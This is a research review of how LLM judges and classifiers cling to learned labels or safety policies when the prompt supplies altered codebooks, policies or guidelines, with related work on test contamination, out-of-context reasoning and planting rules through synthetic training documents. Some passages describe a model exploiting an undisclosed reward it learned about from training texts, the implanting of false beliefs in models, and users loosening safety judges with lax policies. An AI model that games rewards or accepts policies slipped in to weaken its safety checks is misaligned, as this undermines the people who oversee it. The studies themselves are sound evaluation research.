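*When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough* (He, Brandt and colleagues, 2026) tested four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on a harder codebook. The models read a news sentence and chose which of 15 categories described what one political actor did to another. The codebook draws finer distinctions than everyday language does. For example, a hunger strike counts as a threat when someone announces it, a protest while it lasts, and yielding when it ends.

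With the full codebook in its original form, the models labelled 61.9% of 312 test sentences correctly. Reversing the order of the entries barely changed accuracy, which was 62.5%, but it changed 21.2% of the labels. For the tests that renamed categories, He and colleagues report F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of a category's items that a model finds with the share of its choices for that category that are right. F1 was 0.519 with neutral names and 0.081 with swapped names, and the latter is roughly what random guessing among 15 categories would produce. In one swapped codebook, the definition of a threat appeared under the name "aid". Given a sentence in which North Korea threatened to shell a Christmas tree, the model still answered "threaten" instead of "aid".

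The definitions were the same in both tests, so the gap between 0.519 and 0.081 suggests that the models could apply them when no familiar name interfered. But He and colleagues acknowledge that they renamed the entries without removing every mention of the old names from the prompts. The swapped version still included a rule that peacekeepers sent to help count as "aid", for example, and "threaten" as a sample answer. These contradictions may account for some of the failures.

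*Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* (Mishra, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) separates two kinds of failure that a single score mixes together. Its counterfactual codebook rearranges the category definitions so that each one appears under another category's name. Suppose people had placed a text in a particular category. An answer follows the new codebook if it gives the name now paired with that category's definition, and it keeps the original label if it gives the category's original name. Any other valid name does neither, and some answers aren't valid names.

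The table gives the percentage of answers of each type. Mistral 7B labelled 1,000 documents per dataset under ten rearrangements, and Llama 3.3 70B labelled 200 under one.

| Model and dataset | New definition | Original label | Neither | Invalid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, protests in the United States | 10.75 | 55.80 | 32.35 | 1.10 |
| Mistral 7B, violence in Pakistan | 12.87 | 20.93 | 65.34 | 0.86 |
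| Mistral 7B, party manifestos | 3.24 | 30.25 | 57.94 | 8.57 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, protests in the United States | 24.5 | 57.0 | 18.5 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, violence in Pakistan | 24.5 | 45.0 | 30.5 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, party manifestos | 0.0 | 49.5 | 50.5 | 0.0 |

The protest codebook has eight categories, so a model that guessed at random would match the new definition 12.5% of the time. Mistral matched it 10.75% of the time, which is no better than guessing, and matched the original label 55.80% of the time, which is far above chance. On the reports from Pakistan, however, nearly two-thirds of its answers matched neither, so its low adherence there is due more to other errors than to use of the original labels.

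The larger model followed the new definitions more often on two of the three datasets, but it also kept the original label more often on all three, though only slightly on the protest reports. On the 200 documents that both models labelled, Mistral followed the new definition in 16.5%, 6% and 3% of cases. Original names left in the definitions probably lowered the scores here too, because Mishra and colleagues used Halterman and Keith's codebooks and changed only the name attached to each entry. For example, the entry on riots in the Pakistan codebook still begins by defining "a riot", although the entry has a new name.

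Halterman and Keith had recommended fine-tuning on human-labelled examples for models that label poorly, because it raised Mistral's F1 on the reports from Pakistan from 0.53 to 0.82. Mishra and colleagues tested how fine-tuning affects adherence by fine-tuning two small models on each of the three datasets and then giving them the rearranged codebooks. The fine-tuned models were more accurate under the original codebook, but under the rearranged ones the share of answers that kept the original label rose in all six cases, by between 4.6 and 29.4 percentage points. The share that followed the new definitions fell in two cases, showed no reliable change in three, and rose by 2 points in one.

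This result is directly relevant to contamination because fine-tuning is a controlled case of a model learning labels that people had assigned under one codebook. It differs from pretraining on a web crawl that happens to include the dataset. After fine-tuning, the model's answers depended more on those labels, even when the prompt contained a different codebook.

### Thirteen safety judges and two altered policies

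Real rubrics can contradict what a judge learned, because companies and countries disagree about what is safe for a chatbot to discuss. In *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) tested whether judges can apply a safety policy that differs from the usual one. The 13 judges were ten general models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, and three models that their developers had fine-tuned for safety classification. The main dataset had 779 user requests in French, Arabic, Japanese and Korean.

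Human annotators had recorded which of five sensitive topics each request touched, if any, and how severe it was, with neutral information counted as low severity. The topics were misinformation, self-harm, sexual content, child sexual exploitation, and violence and hate. Under the base policy, a request was unsafe if it was high severity in any of these topics. Because the annotators had recorded topic and severity separately, Alloula and colleagues could work out the correct label under a different policy without having the requests annotated again.

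They wrote two altered policies. Policy A made every mention of self-harm safe and every mention of sexual content unsafe. Policy B made any mention of a listed topic unsafe, however neutral, including a question about where to find help for self-harm. The new policies changed the correct label of more than 15% of the requests, but the judges changed only about 5% of their verdicts on average. Their accuracy against the new labels was up to 15 percentage points lower than under the base policy. With no policy in the prompt, their accuracy stayed within 2 points of their accuracy with the base policy, so the base policy was evidently close to what they had already learned.

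These percentages resemble the example of the judge that scores 90%, but they don't mean that adherence was exactly one-third, because some of the changed verdicts may have been wrong and some of the unchanged ones may not have needed to change. The judges already made many mistakes under the base policy, where their balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on safe and on unsafe requests) was only about 67%. A judge that had wrongly called a neutral question about sex unsafe would comply with policy A by repeating that verdict.

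Alloula and colleagues tested whether the judges were simply bad at following unfamiliar policies by giving them an absurd one, in which a text was unsafe if it mentioned a ball sport and safe otherwise. The judges applied this policy to 240 short exchanges about ball sports, other sports and unrelated subjects such as photosynthesis. Most judges labelled more than 95% correctly. The exceptions included two of the safety classifiers, Llama Guard and Nemotron Safety Guard.

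The next test kept the ball-sports policy but used the original requests, none of which mentioned sport. The correct answer was now "safe" every time, including for requests that almost any other policy would forbid. Most judges managed this too, but the Claude models and Tiny Aya, a small model from Cohere, were wrong on 15 to 45% of the requests. Under the base policy, 310 of the 779 requests (40%) were unsafe, so the judges with the highest error rates did about as badly as if the ball-sports policy had not been in the prompt.

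Alloula and colleagues then removed the word "safety" from the task. The judges sorted the same requests into category 1 or category 2, with the same five topics and boundaries. Changing the policies now changed more than twice as many verdicts as before. This fits the idea that the words "safe" and "unsafe" lead judges to apply a fixed standard, just as familiar category names did in the political codebooks.

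The extra changes weren't always right, though. Under policy A, balanced accuracy rose from 57.5% to 68.1%, but under policy B it rose only from 54.1% to 55.9%. When the judges also had a chatbot's reply to assess, their balanced accuracy under policy B fell from 68.4% to 49.4%, which is no better than guessing. Across all datasets and both policies, the neutral labels gave higher accuracy in eight of ten comparisons.

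The two prompts also differed in how directly they defined the categories. The safety version described low and high severity for each topic and then classed high severity as unsafe, so a judge had to take two steps. The version with numbers directly stated which category each kind of request belonged to. These simpler instructions may account for part of the improvement.

Some judges adapted much better than others. GPT-5.2 was consistently among those that changed most with the policy, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet among those that changed least. A judge that responded to one altered policy also tended to respond to the other, with correlations between 0.55 and 0.65. How much a judge adapted did not reliably correlate with its agreement with human labels, so choosing the judge with the highest agreement doesn't ensure that it will follow a new policy. Rigidity may be deliberate in some safety models,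 because users could otherwise loosen a judge's standards by supplying a lax policy.

### Is the prior really to blame?

Swapped definitions probably exaggerate how rigid judges are with sensible guidelines. A person who found the definition of a threat under the heading "aid" might well suspect a misprint and go by the heading, and none of these studies gave the swapped codebooks to human coders for comparison. The altered safety policies avoid this problem because they are coherent, though blunt, and the judges still changed far fewer verdicts than they should have.

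A judge may also fail because it is weak in general. Bagaria and colleagues found that a small judge, Qwen2.5 7B, rarely reversed its verdict when they reversed the criterion. In a companion experiment, they kept the criterion and replaced an answer that satisfied it with one meant to violate it. The judge gave the expected pair of verdicts in only 37.7% of 493 cases. A preference for an old rubric can't explain that, because the rubric hadn't changed. Either the judge often couldn't tell whether an answer met a criterion, or the other small model that wrote the altered texts often failed to make them say the opposite of the originals. Both explanations apply equally to the experiment with reversed criteria, so its low flip rates are poor evidence that the judge preferred a rubric it had learned.

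*Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) reports that four safety judges reacted about as strongly to cosmetic rewordings of a policy as to real changes in it, and that the finding held for a judge of frontier scale. If so, a flip rate means little unless the tester also measures how many verdicts flip when only the wording changes. In the study by Mamaev and colleagues, by contrast, swapping definitions always changed more labels than rewording them.

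Alloula and colleagues also reworded their prompt in three ways, and most judges' accuracy stayed the same. But many individual verdicts can change without affecting accuracy, as He and colleagues found with their reversed codebook. If some of the 5% of verdicts that changed in the safety study changed by chance, the judges responded to the new policies even less than that figure suggests.

The size of the models is a more serious limitation. He and colleagues used no model with more than 9 billion parameters, and Mishra and colleagues relied mostly on one with 7 billion. Their results may not carry over to the much larger models that many evaluators use as judges.

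### Stronger models and what helps them adapt

Two studies from the middle of 2026 tested considerably stronger models. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) gave ten leading models 1,000 conversations between users and chatbots, each with three versions of a policy written for it. The first version had about 16 independent rules. The second added exceptions and conditions, bringing the total to about 29 rules. The third had the same structure as the second but used only fictional concepts, which were defined in the prompt, and had about 33 rules. A model succeeded only if it listed every rule that the conversation broke and no others. GPT-5.5 did this in 54.0% of cases with the first version, 35.3% with the second and 12.9% with the third. Claude Opus 4.7 did so in 58.1%, 30.4% and 13.7%.

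These numbers look worse than they are, because one misjudged rule makes the whole list wrong. If mistakes on different rules were independent, GPT-5.5 would have misjudged about 4% of the rules in each of the first two versions and 6% in the fictional one. The longer policy can therefore explain all of the first drop but not the second. With the same error rate as before, GPT-5.5 would have got about 30% of the 33-rule lists right instead of 12.9%.

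The fictional policies in *SafePyramid* make familiar safety categories less useful, but they don't require answers that contradict what the model learned. *SafePyramid* therefore measures how well models learn unfamiliar rules, which is only part of adherence.

Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *PolicyShiftGuard*, created a direct conflict, using images instead of texts. They asked models whether an image broke the policy in the prompt, and tested nearly every image under some policies that allowed it and others that blocked it. A policy for medical education might permit nudity, while one for a family platform forbids it. They computed ordinary accuracy and a paired score that gives credit only when a model correctly handles a change of policy for the same image. The table gives both, averaged over two groups of policies. The last two rows are a small open model and a version of it that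 Song and colleagues trained for this task.

| Model | Accuracy (%) | Paired score (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.2 | 50.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.8 | 45.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 57.3 | 18.8 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 57.7 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 52.6 | 4.8 |
| PolicyShiftGuard 7B | 78.1 | 72.1 |

Qwen3.5 2B and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had almost the same accuracy, but the Qwen model never handled a change of policy correctly. Even the best commercial model got only about half of the maximum paired score. If that score is the share of opposed pairs in which both verdicts are right, tossing a coin would score 25%, so Claude Sonnet 4.6 must often have given the same verdict under both policies. Human auditors labelled 89% of a sample correctly, so the task is difficult but possible.

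So size and general ability help a judge follow the rubric in the prompt but don't guarantee that it will. The newest models in these tests date from the first half of 2026, and later ones may well do better.

More reasoning seems to help. When Zhang and colleagues raised GPT-5.5's reasoning effort from low to the highest setting, a score that gives credit for nearly complete lists rose by 14.5 points on the fictional policies and 5.5 on those with exceptions, but hardly changed on the plain rules. In the image study, switching on reasoning raised the paired score of a larger Qwen model from 18.6 to 29.8. Alloula and colleagues told their judges to answer without any explanation, which gave them no chance to work through the new policy first, so the results may understate what the same models can do. But reasoning doesn't remove the problem. F1 with swapped names rose only from 0.081 to 0.152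 when He and colleagues added step-by-step reasoning to their full codebook.

Examples in the prompt had a much larger effect. Mishra and colleagues added the 8 to 20 labelled texts most similar to the one the model had to label. When they rearranged the definitions but left the old labels on these examples, Mistral's F1 against the new definitions was between 0.021 and 0.025. When they relabelled the examples to match the new definitions, it rose to between 0.485 and 0.704.

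A judge that gets the right labels with the help of similar examples may be copying their labels instead of applying the definitions. Under the original codebook, Mishra and colleagues also tried taking the most common label among the similar examples, without a language model. On two of the datasets, this achieved 74 to 93% of the improvement that the examples had brought to Mistral, so Mistral may have been copying too. Copying would fail on an item unlike any of the examples.

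Training can also teach a model to read the policy, if the training data include policies that disagree. Song and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-VL 7B and first trained it on many different policies, in random order and with varying names. They then used matched pairs in which the image stayed the same and one policy blocked it while the other let it pass. For each pair, part of the penalty that training tries to reduce was

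max(0, m − (s_block − s_pass))

where s_block and s_pass are the model's scores for "unsafe" under the two policies and m is a fixed margin. The penalty disappears only when the blocking policy raises the score by at least m. Recognising a suspicious image is no help, because the image is the same in both cases and only the policy can make the difference.

The resulting model, PolicyShiftGuard 7B, had a paired score of 70.4 on policies it hadn't trained on, compared with 55.9 for Gemini 3 Flash and 48.4 for GPT-5.4. Mishra and colleagues had fine-tuned their models on labels from one fixed codebook, and those models became more likely to apply it. In Song and colleagues' data, the right answer for the same image changed with the policy, so their model had to learn to use the policy in the prompt.

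## Is the judge recalling a particular guideline or applying a general idea?

When researchers changed the rubric in the prompt, judges often kept verdicts that the new rubric didn't support. They may have remembered the old rubric, but a judge could give the same verdicts without having trained on it. Suppose the library manual has raised its minimum length for a review from seventeen words to twenty-five, and a judge with the new rule in its prompt still passes a twenty-word review. The judge may be recalling the old minimum, applying a general idea that twenty words are enough for a review, or losing track of the new rule.

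The difference affects how an evaluator can fix the problem. A judge whose training ended before the manual came out can't have memorised it, but it could easily have the same general idea of what makes a review complete.

### Other reasons for keeping the old verdict

Label names have everyday meanings, so a judge can sort sentences by the usual meaning of "threat" and ignore the definition under it. Invented names, such as those Fonseca and Cohen used, remove this shortcut. But they also remove a cue that might prompt the judge to recall a memorised codebook, so a judge that improves with invented names may have been relying on either the everyday meanings or the codebook. The developers of *GoLLIE* (2023), a model that extracts information according to written guidelines, varied the wording of the definitions during training so that the model couldn't easily memorise them, and also stopped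 it from exploiting the label names.

Developers also teach models policies after pretraining, and a model could learn such a policy entirely from graded examples, without ever training on a public guideline. Alloula and colleagues suggest that safety training gave their judges a fixed boundary between safe and unsafe. Their evidence is indirect. The judges were about as accurate without the base policy as with it, and the big developers' policies overlap, since OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and others worked together on a standard list of 13 hazard categories. In a separate experiment, giving the judges explanations of recent slang and events raised their average F1 by 0.06. The judges that made most use of these explanations weren't reliably the ones that adapted to new policies. Alloula and colleagues think that using new information and adapting to new policies may depend on different stages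 of training.

A third possibility is that the judge applies a general concept, learned from many texts that each define toxicity or good writing a little differently. If a public guideline is conventional, this concept will be close to it, and the judge will appear to be recalling the guideline.

Finally, a judge may be bad at following instructions, though most of the safety judges did well at applying the rule about ball sports to texts about sport.

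An error points to a particular guideline only if none of these explanations would account for it. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Automated Reporting and Data Systems Categorization* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes such an error. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 2 sorted 30 radiology reports into standard risk categories, including ten liver scan reports to be graded under the 2018 version of a system called LI-RADS. The chatbots repeatedly answered "LR-5V", a category from the 2014 version that later versions had replaced with "LR-TIV". Nobody would arrive at "LR-5V" from ordinary English or a general understanding of liver cancer.

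The label must have come from the 2014 version or from texts that used its categories, such as older radiology papers. This is better evidence of recall than of resistance to the prompt, because the chatbots gave non-existent or outdated categories most often when the prompt named the guideline without supplying it. Claude 2 stopped making these errors when it was given the guideline, but GPT-4, which read the guideline through a plug-in, showed no such improvement.

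### The toxicity study

The main evidence for a general concept comes from Casanova and colleagues, whose paper appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. Their nine models ranged from Mistral 7B to DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters. Each model labelled 1,000 texts per dataset, from sources such as tweets, game chat and comments on Fox News articles. The researchers measured a model's familiarity with a dataset's definition in four steps:

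1. Ask the model to describe, in its own words, what content counts as "toxic", "hateful" or whatever the dataset labels.
2. Use a sentence encoder, a program that turns text into a list of numbers, to convert the description into a vector a and the official definition into a vector d.
3. Compute the cosine similarity, a·d / (|a| |d|), which is higher when the two texts are closer in meaning.
4. Repeat with five other encoders and take the average.

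Across the 54 pairs of model and dataset, this familiarity had a partial correlation of 0.41 with accuracy, as reported earlier. When the prompt included four labelled examples, the correlation was 0.62. The three measures of how closely models continued the datasets' texts had partial correlations of −0.19, −0.15 and −0.16. Casanova and colleagues conclude that accuracy depends on how well a model's concept fits the definition, not on whether the model has memorised text.

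The three continuation measures can't rule out a memorised guideline, because they tested memorisation of the comments, not the definitions. A model could have memorised an official definition without memorising any comments. The models also showed so little memorisation of the comments that there was hardly anything to correlate. On the five main datasets, the average overlap with the real continuation was between 0.001 and 0.084.

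The familiarity score can't be used to distinguish memory of a guideline from a general concept. A model that recited the official definition word for word would get the highest possible score, but so would one that had worked out the same idea from ordinary writing. The score is also too coarse to identify a particular edition, because two manuals that differ only in whether they require seventeen or twenty-five words would produce almost the same vector.

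The familiarity score may also partly reflect the length and format of the definition. Familiarity was lowest for Jigsaw, a set of forum comments, at 0.458, compared with 0.652 to 0.804 for the other four main datasets. Jigsaw's definition is a single sentence about rude comments that drive people out of a discussion, while the others are longer and also describe what doesn't count. If a model gives a detailed description, its answer will resemble a one-sentence definition less, even if the model has memorised that definition.

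Comparing models within each dataset removes that problem, but the correlation still doesn't allow for differences between models. A generally better model may write a better description and label more accurately without one causing the other. The 95% confidence interval, 0.15 to 0.62, is also what the usual formula gives for 54 independent pairs, but these pairs came from only nine models, so they may not be independent. Casanova and colleagues call the evidence correlational. They add that they can't identify which stage of training is responsible, because all nine models had been tuned to follow instructions.

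### The errors that prompting didn't correct

Casanova and colleagues also found that adding instructions or examples to a prompt that only named the concept corrected 34.8% of the labels that models had got wrong. This figure is hard to interpret because at least half of the prompts gave a definition borrowed from a different dataset.

The rate for the official definition can be worked out from other figures in the paper. Adding that definition changed 11.3% of the labels and raised accuracy from 80.3% to 82.0%. On a yes-or-no task, every change either corrects an error or creates one, so

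corrected + spoiled = 11.3
corrected − spoiled = 1.7

which gives 6.5 percentage points corrected and 4.8 spoiled. The models had been wrong on 19.7% of the texts, so the right definition corrected about 33% of the errors, nearly the same as the pooled figure.

Prompting corrected 51.8% of errors made with moderate confidence but only 20.8% of those made with confidence above 90%. A strong prior would produce this gap, but so would mistakes in the human labels, so the remaining errors don't all show a strong prior. If an annotator marked a plainly harmless comment as toxic, a good model will confidently give an answer that is counted as an error, and no definition should change that answer.

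The share of positive labels was 7 to 12 percentage points too low with borrowed definitions that only counted attacks on people's identity, and 9 to 13 points too high with broad ones. The models were evidently using the definitions, and they didn't all just recite one standard. Their stated confidence stayed between 85 and 91% throughout, so it didn't indicate when a definition was the wrong one.

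### Following instructions that aren't in the prompt

It isn't obvious that a model can follow a guideline it saw only in training. It would have to recall the rule without seeing it in the prompt, recognise that it applies, and act on it. *Out-of-Context Reasoning in LLMs* (Evans, 2026) uses the term out-of-context reasoning for cases where a model reaches a conclusion through reasoning that doesn't appear in its context. *Taken out of context* (Berglund, Stickland and colleagues, 2023) gives an example very close to guideline contamination, in which a model trains on a paper that describes a labelled dataset but includes no examples from it, and later uses the description to guess an item's label.

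Berglund and colleagues tested the ability with seven imaginary chatbots. They fine-tuned the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on descriptions such as "Pangolin answers in German". None of the training texts included examples of these chatbots' replies. The researchers asked the model how Pangolin would answer an ordinary English question, and checked whether it replied in German. Another chatbot, Narwhal, had to label the sentiment of a text, which is a simple form of judging.

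When the training data contained 300 identical copies of each description, the model did the right task at most 6% of the time, compared with 2% before fine-tuning, a difference the researchers attribute to noise. With 300 paraphrases instead, it reached 17%. Even the smallest models learned to recite the descriptions, but larger models were better at acting on them. In a harder version, the prompt referred to a chatbot only by an alias, such as its maker's AI assistant. The model had to combine training documents that linked the alias to the chatbot's name with others that linked the name to the task, and even the best model did the right task only 9% of the time.

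If the same is true of guidelines, a rule that many people have explained in their own words should influence a judge more than a rule that appears only in identical copies. Tests for verbatim memory would probably miss that influence.

In another experiment, the training data contained two news sources that gave conflicting descriptions of what each chatbot did. Further texts confirmed one source more often than the other. For chatbots without such confirmation, the model repeated the more reliable source's description 92% of the time, even though that source had been right in only 75% of the confirmed cases. A model trained on two editions of a manual might similarly learn to follow the one that other texts support. But in this experiment the model only had to state the chatbot's task, not perform it.

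The clearest causal evidence comes from a controlled experiment by Berglund and colleagues. They fine-tuned two copies of LLaMA 7B on the same documents, but left the descriptions of Pangolin out of one copy's data. They then trained both copies to write film reviews, with a small reward for positive reviews and a much larger, undisclosed reward for writing in German. The copy trained on the Pangolin descriptions was soon replying in German 88% of the time, while the control never discovered the German reward.

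These models were weak by current standards, and they already knew how to do the tasks, such as answering in German. They also had to answer without reasoning step by step. A current judge could write out a remembered rule in its reasoning and then apply it, so the 17% may greatly understate what is possible today.

In *Analyzing and Internalizing Complex Policy Documents for LLM Agents*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) used a stronger model and much longer instructions. They wanted software agents to follow a company's policy without having it in every prompt. They trained Qwen3 32B on paraphrases of the policy, questions and answers about it, simulated cases, and worked examples of the agent's tasks. They then replaced the policy in the prompt with a short identifier. This did better than training on the worked examples alone, by up to 41% when examples were scarce and up to 22% when the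 policy was most complex. A model can therefore apply written rules from training when the prompt only names the document. But the training data also included simulated cases and worked examples, so the model didn't learn from the rules alone.

*Believe It or Not* (2025) studies models trained on synthetic documents that treat a false claim as true. The models learned the claim best when the documents stated it directly and were consistent with the imagined background. It mattered much less whether the documents looked realistic or came from a credible source. If this applies to guidelines, a model may learn a rule about as well from blog posts as from the official manual.

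*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) compared training facts into a model with supplying them in the prompt. Even a model specially trained to adopt facts from its prompt gave them up more easily when a user argued against them than a model that had learned them from 10,000 documents. A judge may likewise abandon a rubric in its prompt more easily than one learned in training, though the experiment did not test grading.

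### The version test

Researchers could distinguish recall of a particular guideline from use of a general idea in three ways. They could test a judge on two editions of the same public manual, plant a guideline in a model's training data, or compare open models whose training data did and didn't include the guideline. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published either of the first two tests on a judge using a rater manual.

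A version test needs a rule that changed between editions. Suppose the library manual's 2019 edition set the minimum for a complete review at seventeen words and its 2025 edition raised it to twenty-five. The tester puts the 2025 edition in the prompt and has two judges grade 200 reviews, 50 in each of four length bands. The prompt includes each review's length so miscounting can't cause errors. The results in the table are invented.

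| Length in words | Correct under 2019 edition | Correct under 2025 edition | Judge A says complete | Judge B says complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13–16 | incomplete | incomplete | 1 of 50 | 6 of 50 |
| 17–20 | complete | incomplete | 19 of 50 | 10 of 50 |
| 21–24 | complete | incomplete | 20 of 50 | 17 of 50 |
| 25–28 | complete | complete | 49 of 50 | 44 of 50 |

The two editions disagree only about the 100 reviews in the middle bands. Judge A follows the prompt on 61 of them and judge B on 73. Judge A's errors jump from 1 to 19 at exactly seventeen words and then stay level. If the true error rate were the same in both bands, a jump this large would occur about three times in a million. Judge B's errors instead increase gradually with length, which suggests that it is applying a general idea that longer reviews are more complete, or is applying the rule loosely.

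Three further runs would strengthen the case against judge A:

- The tester changes the minimum in the prompt to thirty-one words, which no edition ever used. If the jump stays at seventeen, the number must come from the judge. This run also catches a judge that memorised the 2025 edition, which would pass the original test without using the prompt at all.
- A judge with a training cutoff before 2019 grades the same reviews. If it also has a jump at seventeen, the number isn't specific to the manual.
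- The tester removes the manual's name from the prompt. If the jump disappears, the name was what triggered the memory.

Even then, the number could have come from an article about the manual. The test identifies the content of one guideline, but not where the model learned it.

A version test should use an arbitrary rule that changed between editions, and verdicts that leave no room for generous marking. *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence* (2026) found that GPT-4o sometimes seemed to follow medical guidelines published after its release. In a check of 20 such cases, some recommendations had not changed from an earlier edition, and others required only ordinary tact. In one case, the judge gave credit for mentioning immunotherapy in general when the guideline recommended a particular drug.

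Medicine has many rules suitable for a version test. *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models* (2026) lists real revisions, including a cancer staging scheme that now puts one combination of findings in stage IIIB. A version test could also use the design in *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge* (2026), which gives the model the old recommendation with the new evidence, the old recommendation alone, or neither. The last condition shows what the model recommends without being given either.

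The nearest published experiment tests models' medical knowledge rather than their grading. In *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026) wrote 721 multiple-choice questions about recommendations that had changed between editions of a clinical guideline. Each question offered the current recommendation, the outdated one, two plausible wrong answers and "I don't know". GPT-5 chose the current recommendation 70.7% of the time, the outdated one 15.1%, and the two wrong answers 2.9% combined. We would expect mostly outdated answers among its mistakes if it had learned both editions. But an outdated recommendation may also be a better guess than an answer that was never right, so a model that was guessing could show the same pattern.

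The models often failed to distinguish the editions. When they were asked about the older edition by its year, their accuracy fell to 25–54% of its level for the current one. Guan and colleagues also asked about the same recommendations for every year from 2000 to 2026, and GPT-5 switched from the old rule to the new one at the right time in only 3.6% of cases. An evaluator who names an edition in the prompt without including its text therefore can't rely on the judge to apply that edition.

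### Planting a guideline, and comparing open models

A planting test would give stronger evidence, because the experimenter controls what the model has learned. Take two copies of one open model. Train the first on documents about an invented manual with a minimum of seventeen words, and the second on the same documents with seventeen changed to twenty-one. Include no graded reviews, so that neither copy can learn from labels. Then give both copies a prompt with a minimum of twenty-five words and have them grade reviews of 17 to 20 words. Only the first copy's manual would call these complete, so

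effect of the planted rule = (share the first copy calls complete) − (share the second copy calls complete)

If the shares are 38% and 6%, the planted number accounts for the difference of 32 percentage points. Both copies have the same label names, safety training, general ideas about reviews and ability to follow instructions, so none of these can explain the difference.

In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), a language model writes the documents. For each key fact, it proposes 75 types of document and 40 ideas for each type, then writes between one and ten documents per idea. That comes to about 16,500 documents per fact if every number from one to ten is equally likely. Few rules in real manuals are covered by that many documents, so the experimenter should repeat the test with far fewer. Planting the documents at the end of training also favours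 memory, since no later training text can weaken it. A positive result with this many documents would show that a planted rule can override the prompt, but not that rules in real manuals do.

Researchers can avoid artificially adding a manual to a model's training data by comparing existing open models. They would search public training corpora for the manual's distinctive sentences, then compare judges trained with and without those sentences. But these models usually also differ in size, other training data and later tuning, any of which could affect how they grade.

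Comparing saved copies of a single model, such as a Pythia model, removes most of these differences. The researcher could compare a copy saved before the manual first appears in the training order with one saved afterwards. The later copy will also have improved in general, so the researcher would need to measure the change on a second manual, which appears only after both copies were saved, and subtract that change. But the Pythia models are small and may not be able to apply either manual.

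## What happens when the judge has already seen the test items and their labels?

If a judge has memorised the human labels for a test, its agreement with the human raters doesn't show how it would grade new texts. Search evaluation is the best-documented case, because its test questions, rating instructions and labels have been public for decades, and researchers were testing language models as judges on them by early 2023.

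### What a TREC collection contains

Much of this material comes from the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has organised every year since 1992. A TREC test collection consists of documents, search requests called topics, and relevance judgments, which label how well a document meets a topic. Many topics come with a narrative, a small guideline that explains what counts as relevant for that topic. For the topic "hubble telescope achievements", the narrative excludes pages that only discuss the telescope's shortcomings and repairs.

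Assessors can't judge every document for every topic, so they judge only a pool of the top results from the participating systems. In 1999, the 129 systems and 50 topics in TREC-8 produced a pool of more than 86,000 documents. Judging them took over 700 hours and cost about $15,000. Other researchers can reuse the labels to score new search systems, so NIST puts them online, where a web crawler can find them.

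A judge that has memorised TREC's labels may not be able to use them. The label files contain topic numbers, document identifiers and grades, but no text, while a grading prompt usually contains the text and no identifier. To recall the label, the judge would have to recognise the document and remember its identifier. Berglund and colleagues found that GPT-3 rarely managed to combine facts from separate training documents. Recall would be much easier if the judge had seen a republished version of the data with text and label side by side.

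### An old and a new collection in 2023

*Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment* (Faggioli, Dietz and colleagues, 2023) compared GPT-3.5 with TREC's assessors on two collections, TREC-8 and TREC's 2021 Deep Learning track. The Deep Learning collection came out in the second half of 2021, after GPT-3.5's training data ended in June, so the training data can't have included its labels.

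GPT-3.5 reached a kappa of 0.38 on TREC-8 and 0.40 on the 2021 collection. If it had been reproducing many of the old labels, we might expect a higher figure for TREC-8, but the two tasks differ too much for this comparison to show whether it was. TREC-8 has long documents and detailed descriptions of what the searcher wants, while the 2021 collection has short passages and simple questions. TREC-8 may have been harder, since a second chatbot, YouChat, had a kappa of only 0.07 on it and 0.49 on the 2021 collection.

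The prompts differed too. The TREC-8 prompt described the model as an expert assessor making TREC judgments and included a reminder that a relevant document contains information on the topic of potential value to the user. The prompt for the 2021 collection asked only whether the passage was relevant to the question, so the model had to supply the standard for relevance.

A little arithmetic shows how much memorisation could have gone unnoticed. Suppose the judge recites the human label for a random share m of the items and grades the rest with a kappa of κ₀. Half of the TREC-8 sample was relevant and half was not, which makes the agreement expected by chance 0.5 whatever the judge does, and so

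κ = m + (1 − m) · κ₀

If GPT-3.5 had recited a tenth of the labels, its observed kappa of 0.38 would correspond to a κ₀ of about 0.31. It could have been noticeably worse at judging the long documents, and the recited labels would have hidden the difference.

Changes unrelated to memorisation can have a larger effect than this. When Faggioli and colleagues had GPT-3.5 judge all 10,828 labelled passages in the 2021 collection, using a longer prompt with five worked examples, kappa was 0.26, compared with 0.40 on their first sample. That sample had equal numbers of passages from each grade, whereas most passages in the full set were not relevant, so the prompt may not have caused the whole drop.

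A collection with new labels may still use an old guideline. The Deep Learning track had already run in 2019 and 2020 with the same kind of four-grade scale, so GPT-3.5 could have learned roughly what the grades meant. In trial runs it sometimes answered "relevant" where the official grade was "related", and the researchers changed the prompt to accommodate this. It may have given that answer only because "relevant" is the more common word.

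*Knowledge Synthesis Review Framework* (2026) tested whether models extract facts less accurately from news documents published after their training cutoffs. GPT-5 was right 86.7% of the time on the new documents and 80.0% on the whole set, and Claude and Gemini also did better on the new ones. The new documents were mostly uniform articles from major outlets, which are easier to process. A difference in difficulty like this could hide a real effect of contamination in comparisons of old and new material.

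### What GPT-4 could recall of a collection from 2004

*Large Language Models can Accurately Predict Searcher Preferences* (Thomas, Spielman and colleagues, 2024) described how Microsoft was using GPT-4 to judge results for its search engine Bing. The researchers also tested GPT-4 on a TREC collection from 2004, with 1,000 topic-document pairs for each of three grades. Every prompt contained the query and the grade definitions. They switched five other features on and off in all 32 combinations and measured each one's average effect on kappa.

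| Feature of the prompt | Change in kappa |
|---|---|
| Tells the model that it is a search quality rater | −0.04 |
| Includes the topic's short description | +0.01 |
| Includes the topic's narrative | +0.06 |
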